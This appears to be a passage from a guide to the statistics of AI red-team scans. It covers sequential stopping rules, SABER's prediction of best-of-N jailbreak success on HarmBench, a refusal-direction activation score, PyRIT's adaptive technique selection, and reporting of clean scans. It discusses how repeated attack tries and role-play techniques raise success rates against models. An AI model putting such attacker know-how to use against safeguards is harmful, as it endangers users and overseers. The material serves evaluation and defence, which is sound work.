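Testers often look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. This saves attempts, but an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only when the number of attempts is fixed in advance (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

Suppose attacks on a target have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester wants to show that the rate is below 10%. The tester plans to run 29 attempts and pass the target if none succeeds. If one succeeds, the tester extends the scan to 46 attempts in total and allows one success. If a second succeeds, the tester extends it to 61 attempts and allows two. Each plan alone would wrongly pass the target no more than 5% of the time, but a tester who moves from one to the next will wrongly pass it 9% of the time.

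Hsu and Shekhar's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the tester updates after every attempt. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any point. The method keeps a running score against each possible rate and rules out that rate when its score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted 5% error probability.

A simple version for a scan tests only whether the rate could be 10% or more. The score starts at 1. Each failed attack multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.02/0.10. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a hoped-for rate of 2%, divided by its probability at a rate of 10%. When the score reaches 20, the tester can stop and report a rate below 10%.

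| Successes so far | Attempts needed if fixed in advance | Attempts needed if the tester may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |

Being able to stop at any time takes about a quarter more attempts. Cruder methods need far more. The margin of error in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) would require 296 clean attempts to support the same claim, because it doesn't account for how little results vary when the rate is near zero.

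A tester who needs only a pass or fail result can use the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents, treating a 90% task completion rate as acceptable and 80% as a serious problem. The equivalent for a scan is an acceptable ASR of 10% and an unacceptable one of 20%. With a 5% risk of failing an acceptable target and a 10% risk of passing an unacceptable one, the test would pass a target after 20 straight failed attacks and fail it after five straight successful ones.

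A plan with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates needs about 109 attempts. *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the target is acceptable and 34 if it isn't. The standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the 34 looks too low, but the sequential test still needs only about half as many attempts as the fixed plan. The test assumes that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success. The ASR when it stops is a biased estimate, because a chance run of successes or failures may have triggered the stop.

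Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval becomes narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned attempts each, optstop skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The trials measured general abilities such as mathematics and writing. In the three with right-or-wrong answers, which most resemble a safety scan, optstop still used roughly 320 to 820 attempts.

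Any such rule can stop too early when successes are rare, because a run of failures narrows the interval. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times as wide as it is. With a uniform prior and the default 97% interval, this would raise the number of straight failures needed to reach a width of five percentage points from about 80 to about 420. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately. The tool also assumes that the prompts in each group are interchangeable and come in random order.

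Teams that scan every night may want an alarm for a rising attack success rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm that limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole period. The tester sets a reference rate in advance, and the alarm sounds when the results are, on average, at least 20 times as likely under higher rates as under the reference rate.

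In a simplified version with a reference rate of 1% and a single higher rate of 10%, each success multiplies the score by 10 and each failure by 0.91. Two successes in the first 18 attempts would set off the alarm. After 100 failures, however, setting it off would take six successes in a row, so a team should restart the score with each new version of the target. The results needn't be independent, but the chance of success must never exceed the reference rate, whatever the earlier results were. Repeats can break this condition, because a prompt that has just succeeded is likely to succeed again.

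### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a method that uses fewer tries to predict how many requests an attacker would get through with many tries each.

SABER assumes the beta-binomial model described earlier, with a separate, fixed chance of success for each request, and fits it to the number of successes for each request. If A(n) is the share of requests with at least one success in n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is

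A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α is one of the two parameters of the beta distribution. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

The team tested 12 combinations of attack, target and judge on 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points, partly because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. Single tries can also mislead when comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack on the first try but better by the 15th.

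SABER's "small" budget is large compared with a default scan's, since 100 tries at each of 159 requests is 15,900 attempts. But SABER can work with less. In one example with ten tries per request, or 1,590 attempts, it predicted 93.05% for 50 tries, and the measured figure was 93.3%. Cutting the number of requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

The method doesn't work on a clean scan, which contains no information about α. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of requests had succeeded after 1,000 tries, so these targets are very different from one that resists nearly everything. The formula also implies that every request will eventually succeed, but some may never. The judge's false alarms accumulate over so many tries, too.

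### Why eleven prompts can be enough for a different measurement

Huang and colleagues, whose timings appear above, defend a sample of only 11 harmful prompts. Their method reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) just before the model starts to answer, and doesn't examine its replies.

One scan starts with a model that has good safety training and averages its activations over 11 harmless prompts and over 11 harmful ones. The difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction". The scan then measures how closely a related model's activations align with this direction on the harmful prompts and on 11 jailbreak versions of them, and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100.

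To check the sample size, the team drew 11 prompts at random from pools of 200 and repeated this 1,000 times. For harmful prompts, the average alignment was 0.370, and the standard deviation between samples was 0.018, about 5% of the average. For jailbreak prompts, the standard deviation was about 18% of the average. By comparison, 11 independent attack attempts with a true attack success rate of 15% have a standard error of 10.8 points, or 72% of the rate. The alignment measurement gives a finely graded number for each prompt instead of a yes or no, so a few prompts provide much more information.

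The score followed behaviour fairly well. Across 18 models not used to set the scale, it had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that failed, and it ranked 83% of pairs of models correctly. But it doesn't estimate the ASR. Every reference model scores about 97.7 by design, although the Llama reference complied with 11% of harmful requests and the Qwen reference with 24%. Two other Llama models had similar alignment on harmful prompts, at 0.064 and 0.074, but their ASRs were 94% and 28%.

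The method needs access to the model's internals, a related reference model and several other models with known ASRs to set the scale. The 1,000 resamples used one Llama model and kept the refusal direction fixed, so they don't show how much the direction depends on the first 11 prompts. Huang and colleagues recommend the score for deciding which versions of a model to test properly, and it doesn't justify judging a chatbot on 11 replies.

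### Letting the scanner choose its attacks

PyRIT's adaptive scan saves attempts by favouring techniques that have worked. According to Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios*, the scan tries untested techniques first, then picks the most successful technique so far 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. It moves on to the next objective after a success or, by default, after three techniques. With 28 objectives and ten techniques, this takes at most 84 attempts instead of 280, not counting the baseline.

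The approach finds flaws quickly. In one of Microsoft's sample runs, only one of seven undisguised requests succeeded, but six of the seven succeeded with one of two techniques, after 14 further attempts. Microsoft's approach relies on techniques that worked on earlier objectives also working on later ones, which is less likely when the objectives are very different.

The ASR from such a scan is hard to interpret. The report for the sample run gives an overall success rate of 46% from 28 results, but seven of those are per-objective summaries that PyRIT stores alongside the individual attempts. The scan made 21 attempts, of which seven succeeded (33%). Without the baseline, the rate is 6 of 14 attempts (43%) or 6 of 7 objectives (86%).

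Even the correct count wouldn't estimate the average success rate across techniques, because the scanner uses the strong ones more often. Comparing techniques is also risky. The scanner tries a technique less often after a few unlucky failures, and a technique it tries second faces only the objectives on which the first one failed. In the sample run, every first choice failed, so both techniques faced all seven objectives. Role play succeeded on five and the other technique on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 by McNemar's test).

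A tester can get both benefits by splitting the budget between two scans. The first is adaptive and finds the strongest technique. The second applies that technique to a fixed number of new, randomly drawn objectives. This gives an ordinary ASR for the technique, and the calculations for independent attempts apply to it. Choosing objectives adaptively is less promising. When Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to pick the most informative test questions, random choice sometimes did better.

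### What to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 entries for a red-team test that found nothing. The short version below fills in its main entries for a clean PyRIT scan of 80 attempts. The row for the judge is an addition to Kaur's template, included because Monteuuis and colleagues found that the judge's temperature alone can change the ASR by more than 50 points.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
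| Harm and attacker | HarmBench requests; a user who sends ready-made disguises |
| Procedure | Fixed text changes, no adaptive attacks |
| What counts as one trial | One prompt with one reply |
| Successes and trials | 0 of 80 |
| Objectives, techniques, replies per prompt | 4, 20, 1 |
| Correlation within an objective | 0.3, assumed |
| Upper bound if attempts are independent | 3.7% |
| Upper bound allowing for the correlation | 12.6% |
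| Judge | Model, temperature, sensitivity and specificity |
| Success rate of the same scan on a known weak model | Not measured |
| Success rate on a model known to be acceptable | Not measured |

An example from Kaur shows why a report should define a trial. Anthropic reported in its published description of its Claude 2 model that four of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. A reader can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that drew such a reply (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but can't work out the share of replies that were harmful.

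With these entries filled in, a tester can replace "0% ASR" with a sentence that the scan supports:

> We used PyRIT to apply 20 fixed text changes to each of 4 random HarmBench requests, and its judge flagged no successes in the 80 attempts. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same request, the success rate for such attempts is below 12.6% with 95% confidence. We did not test adaptive attacks.
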